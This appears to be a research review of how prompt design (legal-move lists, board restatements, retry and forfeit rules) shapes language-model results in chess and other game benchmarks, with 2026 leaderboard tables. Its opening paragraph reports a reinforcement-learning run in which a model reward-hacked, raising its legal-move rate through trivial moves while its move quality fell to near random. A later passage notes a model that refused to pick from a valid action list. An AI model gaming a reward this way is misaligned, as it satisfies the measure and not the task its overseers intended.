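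Some gains in legality come without much improvement in the choice of moves. The researchers treat frequent "trivial" moves as reward hacking, meaning the model earns reward without getting much better at the task. In one run trained only on choosing a move, reinforcement learning raised the legal rate from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of the model's legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52, close to random, and 55% of its moves were trivial.

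### Withdrawing the list

A training run could also start with a list in every prompt and then leave it out more and more often. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues report trying this.

*VAM* (2026) includes the full list of legal moves, in UCI notation, in every training prompt. Some prompts also give a shorter list that the model has to choose from, and a legal move outside that list counts as invalid. This lets the trainers control which moves the model tries, but it doesn't teach the model to play without a list.

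*Mixture of Masters* (2026) tries to train models to play legally without a list. It starts with chess models trained on grandmasters' games and uses reinforcement learning to reward legal moves. The models still choose among those moves using the patterns they learned from the games. One reason the paper gives for this approach is that a list isn't always available, since Kaggle's Game Arena, a public competition for language models, doesn't provide one for chess.

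Gradually withdrawing the list would also help explain the drop in the trained Qwen3-8B's play. If the model can judge moves well but has only learned to do so from a list, a fairly small amount of training without one should recover much of its top-move rate. If it can't reliably find candidate moves, recovery should be slower, and its precision on single pieces should rise along with its top-move rate.

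## Do the findings hold in other games?

The findings probably hold broadly in other games, but few experiments outside chess test them directly by changing only the list of legal moves or the current position in the prompt. Most studies of other games use one prompt throughout. *LMAct* (2024) is an exception. It compares prompts with and without the legal actions for each model and task, and reports the results in an appendix. This comparison was a preliminary step with a single demonstration in the prompt, and the main experiments vary the number of demonstrations instead.

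Looser comparisons from puzzles, card games, Diplomacy and text adventures give some idea of which features of a game matter.

### Few legal moves can still be hard to find

A game can have many legal moves but very simple rules for deciding which moves are legal. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) asks models to pick a valid move in six games, including Gomoku (five in a row) and Reversi. In Gomoku, a player can move to any empty point. In Reversi, a new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of the player's colour, so the player has to search outward from each empty square.

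Restating the board should help much more in Reversi than in Gomoku, though this still needs to be tested. Stones in Gomoku never move or change colour, so the record of moves already shows where each stone is and whose it is, and any point that isn't in the record is legal. The record of a Reversi game also gives every occupied square, but trapped discs change colour, sometimes many at once, so a player has to replay the whole game to know whose they are.

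*AutoHarness* reports legal-move rates for 16 one-player games from TextArena, a large collection of text games. Some of these games normally list the available moves, but the researchers removed these lists. The table shows seven of the 16 games. GPT-5.2 played with thinking off and with thinking set to high.

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2, no thinking | GPT-5.2, high thinking |
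|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the Number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2048 | 96.6% | 98.4% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 100% |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 83.1% | 60.2% | 77.8% |

The number of legal moves explains little about how often players fail in these games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, the player slides tiles into a single gap, so at most four moves are legal, yet three of the four players failed on 12–15% of their answers. Guess the Number offers more choices, and none of them failed. The difference is that a legal slide depends on where the gap is, while any number in the right range is a legal guess.

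Minesweeper's rule for legal moves is as simple as Gomoku's, since a player can open any unopened cell. But three of the players failed on 11–19% of their answers, possibly because one move can open a large part of the board. Misreading the grid's coordinates could also explain these failures.

With high thinking, GPT-5.2 moved legally every time in 14 of the 16 games, although it played each game only five times. The clear exception was Peg Jump, where a peg must jump over a neighbour into an empty hole. As in chess, a list of legal moves probably matters less for strong thinking models, but they can still make illegal moves in a simple-looking puzzle. Awkwardly, the prompt told all the players to choose from the valid moves listed in the game information, even where the researchers had deleted that list.

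### What help with legality is worth

*AutoHarness* also compares the same model with and without help in avoiding illegal moves, but the help is a program that checks whether a move is legal, rather than a list of legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one for each game. When the model played, the harness rejected any answer that failed the check and prompted the model again with a warning. The reward runs from 0 to 1, and each figure comes from 20 plays.

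| Game | Legal rate, no checker | Legal rate, checker | Reward, no checker | Reward, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 |

The checker made illegal moves rare in all four puzzles, but it clearly improved the results in only two. In the Fifteen Puzzle, the model still couldn't plan a solution. In Bandit (last row), where the player chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, the reward fell by almost half although legality didn't change. This suggests that chance can change the results considerably, so the small gains in Minesweeper and the Fifteen Puzzle are weak evidence that the checker helped.

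The value of such help also depends on the penalty for an illegal move. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker harness that doesn't list the legal actions. After two illegal actions in a row, the harness makes the player check if there is no bet to call, and fold otherwise. The player loses at most the chips already bet on that hand, so occasional illegal actions do far less damage than a forfeit in chess.

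Other harnesses end the game after too many invalid moves. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) disqualifies a player after more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku. Forfeit rates therefore depend partly on the harness, as they do in chess.

### Tracking the state of a card game

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has the nearest equivalent to a restated board. Players build five coloured stacks, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from clues. A clue that points out a player's red cards also implies that the player's other cards aren't red, so the clues determine what each card could still be, much as the moves in chess determine the position.

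*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and listed the legal moves in every prompt. In one setting, the game program worked out each card's possible colours and numbers and put them in the prompt. In another, four thinking models had to work these out themselves and keep notes, which the harness returned to each model on its next turn.

All four models scored lower when they had to keep track of the game themselves. Over 40 games per setting, the average drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In chess, too, o3 coped best without the board. Since the players had a list of legal moves throughout, the drop reflects worse choices from that list. Part of the drop may come from the extra work of writing the notes.

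Ramesh and colleagues tried a minimal prompt, with only what the players had learned directly about their cards. Most thinking models scored higher with the fuller prompt, which included the program's deductions, than with the minimal one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. All but one of the other models scored lower with the fuller prompt, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 4.1 points. This looks like the chess result, where restating the board helped thinking models move legally but didn't help the rest. However, the fuller prompt also contained strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities, which could have confused the weaker models.

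A smaller experiment tests some of these changes separately. Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which included the deductions, and 15.4 without them. The difference could be chance, but the deductions clearly didn't help much. With a prompt that supplied them and also asked for the probability of each card, the model averaged 16.1. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't been using the deductions effectively, so extra information about the position may not help much unless the prompt also gets the model to use it.

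Ramesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on both kinds of prompt. Judging by the gains they report, its score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 when it was given the program's deductions and from about 1.7 to 8.3 when it had its own notes instead. The gap between the two didn't close, but the model became much better at playing without the deductions, which suggests that training on both kinds of prompt is worth trying in chess.

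### Games that no model has seen

Chess is unusually familiar to language models, so newly invented games are a useful contrast. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent and code two-player games, then kept 126 after filtering out broken or unsuitable ones. Every prompt contained the rules, the current state and a list of valid moves. Each model played 30 rounds of every game against a program trained by playing against itself.

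Non-thinking models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7–10% of their games, while the thinking models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31–36%. Most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary losses, and only a small share came from invalid moves. The games were winnable, because Verma and colleagues kept only those where another trained program could beat the opponent more than 80% of the time. With a list of legal moves, a model can evidently stay within unfamiliar rules and still play poorly. But the researchers never removed the list, so their results don't measure how much it helped.

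Their lists also contain less information than a list of chess moves, where an entry such as g1f3 names the squares involved. Each entry in their lists is just a number, and a separate description explains what the numbers mean. In *Number Duel*, for example, players choose from a set of numbers, and entry 0 stands for playing a 1. A player with 1, 2 and 5 left sees the valid moves 0, 1 and 4. Answering "5" to play the 5 would be illegal, even if the player understood the game.

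In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between finishing a game and playing it well. Their ten games include tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and simple forms of poker. Every model finished at least 90% of its games, but in the deterministic games with no hidden information, the models almost always lost to a standard search program. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama-3-70b. The researchers varied the reasoning instructions but not the information about the game, so the study doesn't test the effect of listing the legal moves either.

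### When the list gets too long

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, which fit easily in a prompt. Legal moves are much harder to list in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe, because each player gives orders to all their armies and fleets at once. A player with ten units and 15 possible orders for each has 15^10 combinations, or about 577 billion, but listing the orders unit by unit takes only 150 entries.

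A list of each unit's legal orders doesn't show how the orders fit together. France can order its army in Marseilles to move to Burgundy and its army in Paris to support that move. If the army in Marseilles does something else, the support is wasted. If both armies try to move to Burgundy, they block each other. Each of these orders can appear in the list, so a player can choose a legal order for every unit and still have a plan that makes no sense.

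Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, put all the legal orders in the prompt, along with a detailed description of each unit's surroundings. The game program still rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The researchers note that orders succeed less often as the prompt grows, and each additional unit makes it longer. Many models also defaulted to ordering units to stay in place, which is always legal. Mistral-Small did this with 58.9% of its orders until more aggressive instructions reduced the figure to 24.1%.

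Duffy and colleagues replayed one turn many times with Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Its orders succeeded more often when the prompt repeated the possible moves as a short list in addition to the detailed description. This controlled test shows the effect of a clearer list, but it can't show the effect of having a list at all, because the moves were already in the prompt. The success rate also doesn't isolate legality, because a legal order can fail when another army blocks it.

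Removing past orders from the prompt also helped in Diplomacy, but in chess, adding the move history to a restated board slightly improved GPT-4.1's play. Duffy and colleagues observed that models tended to follow old Diplomacy orders, which may explain the difference. Those orders can stop being usable when units move. For example, an army that has left Paris can't use an order that starts from Paris.

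*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) uses a shorter list. The prompt lists each unit with the places it can reach, and the code has a switch to remove those places. A harness can sometimes compress a list further. In the poker games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each player starts a hand with 200 chips, and the first bets are 1 and 2. The first player to act can raise to any whole number from 4 to 200, which a harness could write as 197 entries or as one range.

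In text adventures, the player types commands in ordinary words. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) estimates that a 2,000-word vocabulary allows 1.6 × 10^13 possible commands of up to four words. Most of these are nonsense, so Jericho, a widely used set of 33 text adventures, can give the player a list of valid actions. *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), which introduced Jericho, calls this list a handicap, meaning help that makes the games easier. In *AgentBoard* (2024), the player has to use a separate command to see the list.

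*Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) includes an exchange in which ChatGPT wouldn't choose from a list of only 16 valid actions. It first claimed that there was no valid option, then complained that "down" was missing from the list. This is a single exchange with a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Lists that reveal hidden information

In some games with hidden information, a list of legal moves is still fair because it reveals none of that information. In poker, the legal bets depend on the chips, which everyone can see. In Hanabi, a player may only give clues about cards in other players' hands, which the player can already see.

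Text adventures are different because the computer finds the valid actions by trying them. *Interactive Fiction Games* describes a program that saves the game, tries each combination of a command and the available objects, restores the saved game after each attempt, and lists the combinations that changed the game world. A player who sees "lift rug" in the list therefore knows, without using a turn, that lifting the rug will do something. The program can also take its objects from the game's internal records, so the list might name something the player hasn't noticed.

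*Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) avoids this by having a language model generate likely commands from the text. Some of these commands may have no effect, but they don't reveal hidden information from the game.

The problem is most serious in Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. An umpire rejects illegal attempts, and the player's first legal attempt becomes the move. Suppose that Black can't see White's pieces in the example position with the pinned knight, but receives the usual list of 28 legal moves. None of them moves the knight on c6. Knights jump over other pieces, so Black can conclude that the knight is pinned and that White has a bishop or queen on b5 or a4. Black also learns from the entry e5d4 that something is on d4.

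Without the list, Black would have to try a knight move to discover the pin, and would be stuck with that move if it turned out to be legal. The list changes the game by revealing the pin without that risk. A fair list would contain every move that Black can't rule out from its own pieces and the umpire's announcements, including c6d4. Some of these moves would be illegal, so a rejected attempt would be a normal way to learn about the position rather than a sign that the player had misunderstood the rules.

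## What do current chess tests show their players, and what do the scores mean?

Most current chess tests show the board on every turn, but they differ in whether they list the legal moves and in how many illegal moves they allow. Without a list, the best models of 2026 make illegal moves so rarely that these decide few of their games, while weaker models still lose many games that way. A rating depends on both how often a model makes illegal moves and how well it plays otherwise, so the same model can have very different ratings on two tests.

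### The harnesses side by side

The table below introduces two tests whose names are similar to those of other tests. ChessBenchLLM is a public leaderboard on which models play each other and chess engines. It is separate from ChessBench, the benchmark that the doubtful 8% and 73% figures come from. Chess Arena is a server that anyone can connect a model to, and it is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' ChessArena.

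| Test | Moves so far | Board | Legal-move list | Attempts | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues, LLM CHESS | No | On request | On request | Three in each of up to ten exchanges per move | Loss |
| Liu and colleagues, ChessArena | Last ten | Yes | Optional | Six per move | Loss |
| Liu and colleagues, Blindfold mode | All | No | Optional | Six per move | Loss |
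| Kaggle's Game Arena, chess from text | Optional | Yes | No | A limited number of retries | Loss |
| ChessBenchLLM | All | Yes | No | One retry | Loss |
| Chess Arena | Depends on the connected program | Yes | Yes | Several | Illegal attempts count in a separate column |

The Kaggle row combines two sources. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models in the August 2025 launch event received text, could not use tools such as a chess engine, and got no list of legal moves. The README for the harness, by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, says that every prompt contains the position and the player to move, and that testers can add the move history and the list of legal moves. It does not give the number of retries.

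Rules can also change between versions of one test. Saplin, who started LLM CHESS and is one of Kolasani's co-authors, described an early version that allowed three mistakes per move instead of three attempts per exchange.

Some harnesses, including ChessBenchLLM and Fingolfin7's *A Harness for LLM Chess*, also give the model its own earlier reasoning. Fingolfin7 keeps a separate conversation for each player, so a plan made on move 8 is still available on move 12. A player with this record has help that a player in LLM CHESS lacks, even if both see the same board.

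### What a score measures under each prompt

A history-only game tests state tracking, move generation and move selection together, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed. Fingolfin7 argues that many apparent chess failures come from making the model reconstruct the board.

A model that is given the current position but not the legal moves still has to work out which moves are legal and choose one. Epoch AI's chess puzzles use this kind of prompt for single positions, and in December 2025 it reported a best score below 40%. The puzzles have no forfeits, but an illegal answer and a weak legal one both score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

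When a model can see a list of legal moves, a chess test measures how well it selects moves and follows instructions. Kolasani and colleagues had models play against a random player and let them request the legal moves at any time. The non-thinking models still lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, and the thinking models lost 24.4% this way. These failures include invalid commands as well as illegal moves.

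Qwen2.5-Max played 30 games against an opponent that moves at random. It followed the instructions in every game, and the list of legal moves let it finish them, but it drew 96.7% of them. Its games lasted 197 half-moves on average, just short of the limit of 200.

### Retries and error messages

After an illegal move, the Game Arena harness can repeat the prompt unchanged, add a note that the move was illegal, or add the note and explain which rule the move broke. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recommend the note without the explanation. In the example position, a player that tries Nxd4 learns from the note only that this move is illegal. An explanation that the move exposes the king would rule out all five of the knight's moves, so the harness would have done part of the move generation for the player.

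Suppose a player keeps trying to move the pinned knight but never repeats a rejected move. In ChessArena it could try all five knight moves and still play a legal move on its sixth attempt, while in ChessBenchLLM it would lose the game on its second attempt. In LLM CHESS, the error message includes the FEN, which helps a player that never requested the board.

The part of the harness that reads the answer can also help the player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues provide a parser that accepts loosely written moves and compares them with the legal ones. If an answer fits several legal moves, the parser picks one at random. They also offer a second language model to find the move in a long reply. Saplin at first required exact commands, which worked well with OpenAI's models, but had to accept looser replies when he added other developers' models.

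Matching an answer to the legal moves can hide a mistake. If a player overlooks that its knight on c6 is pinned and writes Ne7, intending to move that knight, the harness finds only one legal Ne7 and plays it with the other knight.

Kaggle's guide to writing harnesses recommends following an unreadable answer with a retry prompt that quotes the last 500 characters of the reply and gives an example in the right format. This prompt helps with formatting and reveals little about the position.

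### How much the retry rule can change a rating

ChessBenchLLM gives a model one retry after an illegal move. Under its rules, a second illegal move forfeits the game, as under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation. FIDE counts illegal moves over the whole game, but ChessBenchLLM's wording could also mean two failures in a row at the same move. On that reading, a model could make many illegal moves without forfeiting, as long as each retry was legal.

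Take a player whose attempts are legal 98% of the time, and assume that the attempts are independent. If two failures at the same move lose the game, its chance of a forfeit in a game of 40 moves is

1 − (1 − 0.02^2)^40 ≈ 1.6%

If two failures anywhere in the game are enough, the player avoids a forfeit only by making no illegal attempts or exactly one. Its chance of a forfeit is then

1 − 0.98^40 × (1 + 40 × 0.02) ≈ 20%

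Suppose the same player would score 76% against some opponent if it never forfeited, a lead of 200 Elo points. Playing the same chess, it would score about 75% under the first rule, a lead of about 190 points, and about 61% under the second, a lead of under 80 points.

### The standings in 2026

The most complete recent standings come from ChessBenchLLM, which shows players the board and the move history but no list of legal moves. These are selected results from 15 November 2026. Brackets show the thinking setting, and the legal rate counts only first attempts.

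| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
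| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | Mar 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | Apr 2026 | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | Apr 2026 | 103 | −90 to 295 | 20 | 93.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (no thinking) | Jan 2026 | −202 | −521 to 118 | 11 | 80.4% |

On this scale, the random player has a rating of 400 and Maia-1100, which imitates a human amateur, has 1628. The rating ranges of the first five models overlap, so their order is uncertain. Some entries on the full leaderboard are based on a single game.

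Legal-move rates don't explain most of the rating differences near the top. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on its high setting, gave a legal first answer 99.2% of the time over 52 games, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra. Its rating was 681, more than 1,300 points below Astra's, and most of that gap must come from worse moves.

The strongest non-thinking model is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 2023 text-completion model that stood out in Dynomight's experiments. It has a rating of 1643 and a legal rate of 99.6% over 118 games. GPT-5.5 without thinking is rated more than 1,500 points lower.

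Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard in early February 2026, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), HKU SPACE's repost of Google's announcement. This ranking should be more reliable than one from a short tournament, because Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that every pair of models would play over a hundred matches.

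Chess Arena's standings from 5 September 2026 are based on far fewer games. No model had played more than six, and Claude Opus 5 led with a rating of 1779 after winning both of its games. Chess Arena gives every player the list of legal moves, but Opus 5 still made about one illegal attempt in 75 moves, and DeepSeek V4 Flash made about five in the 22 moves of its only game.

### Do illegal moves still decide games?

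In 2025, language models often lost chess games by making illegal moves. *AutoHarness* reports that such moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition. Stronger models did better, and a chess column in *The Spectator* noted that most games in Kaggle's exhibition ended in checkmate.

The legal rates of the leading 2026 models suggest that forfeits are now uncommon. GPT-6 Astra lost 28 of its 61 games, and its legal rate was 99.5%. Assuming independent errors and 40-move games, it would forfeit about one of the 61 games even under the stricter reading of the forfeit rule. Errors may well cluster in hard positions, as they did for GPT-4.1. But even if every illegal first attempt had led to a forfeit, the expected number would be about 11, fewer than half of Astra's losses.

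On its highest setting, GPT-5.5 lost 29 of 55 games. The expected number of forfeits is about 21 under the stricter rule and about two under the looser one, so illegal moves could explain most of its losses or very few of them, depending on which rule the harness uses.

At the bottom of the table, illegal moves decide many games. ChessBenchLLM's random player has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. A random player is bad at checkmating, and in Saplin's simulations White won only 10.5% of games when both sides moved at random. Most of the 1,458 wins must therefore be forfeits, though many of the opponents were older models. ChessBenchLLM's December 2025 game log shows several of these older models forfeiting within two or three moves.

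### Why ratings from different harnesses don't match

OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 758 in LLM CHESS on its low thinking setting, 1334 in ChessBenchLLM, and 1948 in ChessArena when given the board but no list of legal moves. The tests anchor their scales differently. LLM CHESS uses an engine rated about 250 on chess.com at its weakest level and about 125 points higher at each level above that. ChessBenchLLM uses engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess, and assigns 400 to a player that picks moves at random because that is the lowest rating Lichess gives. In ChessArena, the random player finished with a rating of 1524.

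Subtracting the random player's rating doesn't make scores from different tests comparable. o3 leads the random player by about 930 points in ChessBenchLLM and about 420 in ChessArena. In LLM CHESS, o3 won 90% of its games against the random player and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 510. The tests differ in their opponents, thinking settings and penalties for illegal moves, and no single adjustment removes the effects of these differences.

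Even the order of the models can change between tests. The Claude-written summary of *ChessBench*, dated 28 July 2026, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 1149 and GPT-5.5 second with 1119, while ChessBenchLLM puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini by at least 1,500 points. The summary also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.890 for "coherence", the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. In games of 40 moves, that score would require about 99.7% of moves to be legal, but ChessBenchLLM measured 96.8% to 98.0% for GPT-5.5 with thinking on. The difference may come from the harnesses, or the summary may be wrong.

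Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, according to the explanatory page of the LLM CHESS leaderboard from Kolasani and colleagues. This applies to comparisons with people too. ChessBenchLLM converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2132 on the FIDE scale, but its rules page predicts that models would do worse against humans, who are better at finding and exploiting a recurring weakness.

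### Should a test supply the list?

The practical reason to list the legal moves is that weak models can't finish enough games without the list. Liu and colleagues gave it to most of their players for this reason. If a model forfeits on its third move, the game contains almost no information about its strategy. The list also makes it easier to compare how well two models choose moves, because it reduces the difference in how often they break the rules.

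The argument against listing the legal moves is that keeping to the rules is part of playing chess, and a model that needs a list can't do it unaided. Saplin asks whether the list turns the game into picking an item from a menu. Results with the board hidden show that most of the larger models do more than that, but a list in SAN can still reveal which moves are captures or checkmates. *AutoHarness* gives a broader reason for leaving the list out. In many real tasks, nobody lists the possible actions, so an agent has to work them out from feedback.

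There is much less reason to give strong models a list of legal moves than there was in 2025. A model with a legal rate of 99.5% can finish its games without the list, and omitting it lets the tester measure legality with little downside. For a model such as Kimi K2.5, with a legal rate of 80%, a rating from games without the list mostly measures forfeits. Testers need to run such models both with and without the list and give each condition a separate rating.

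*AutoHarness* offers a compromise. The model gets no list of legal moves but can write a program to check its moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a first version for each game, the researchers ran it in the game, and the model revised it after seeing up to five of its errors. A search procedure chose which version to revise next, balancing the most accurate versions against those it had explored less. Games took 14.5 rounds of revision on average, and chess took 64. The final chess program made no errors in ten test runs of 1,000 steps.

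Across 16 two-player games including chess, Gemini 2.5 Flash with these programs won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash with a program won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without one. The paper also describes a variant in which the program proposes legal moves and the model ranks them, so the model in effect writes its own list of legal moves. A score from such a system measures programming and learning from errors as well as playing skill, and belongs in a separate column from the score of the model alone.

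### What a report of results should include

The most useful thing to publish is one complete prompt from the middle of a game, along with the messages the player gets after an illegal move or an unreadable answer. These show whether the player had the board, the move history, the list of legal moves or its own earlier reasoning, and in which notation. A test's report also needs to state the number of attempts allowed, whether that count restarts on each move, how leniently the harness parses answers, the thinking setting and the token limit.

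Legal-move rates should count only first attempts, as they do on ChessBenchLLM, because later attempts come after extra help. Tests should count illegal moves separately from unreadable answers, and separate forfeits by cause. On Chess Arena, two players forfeited a game without attempting an illegal move, probably because they ran out of time or disconnected.

Readers need to see a rating alongside its range, the number of games, the opponents and the random player's rating in the same harness. The LLM CHESS leaderboard also plots each model's win rate, excluding losses from failed instructions, against the share of the maximum game length it completed. Readers need both measures because the win rate leaves out games lost to failed instructions, which favours models that fail to follow instructions in difficult positions.
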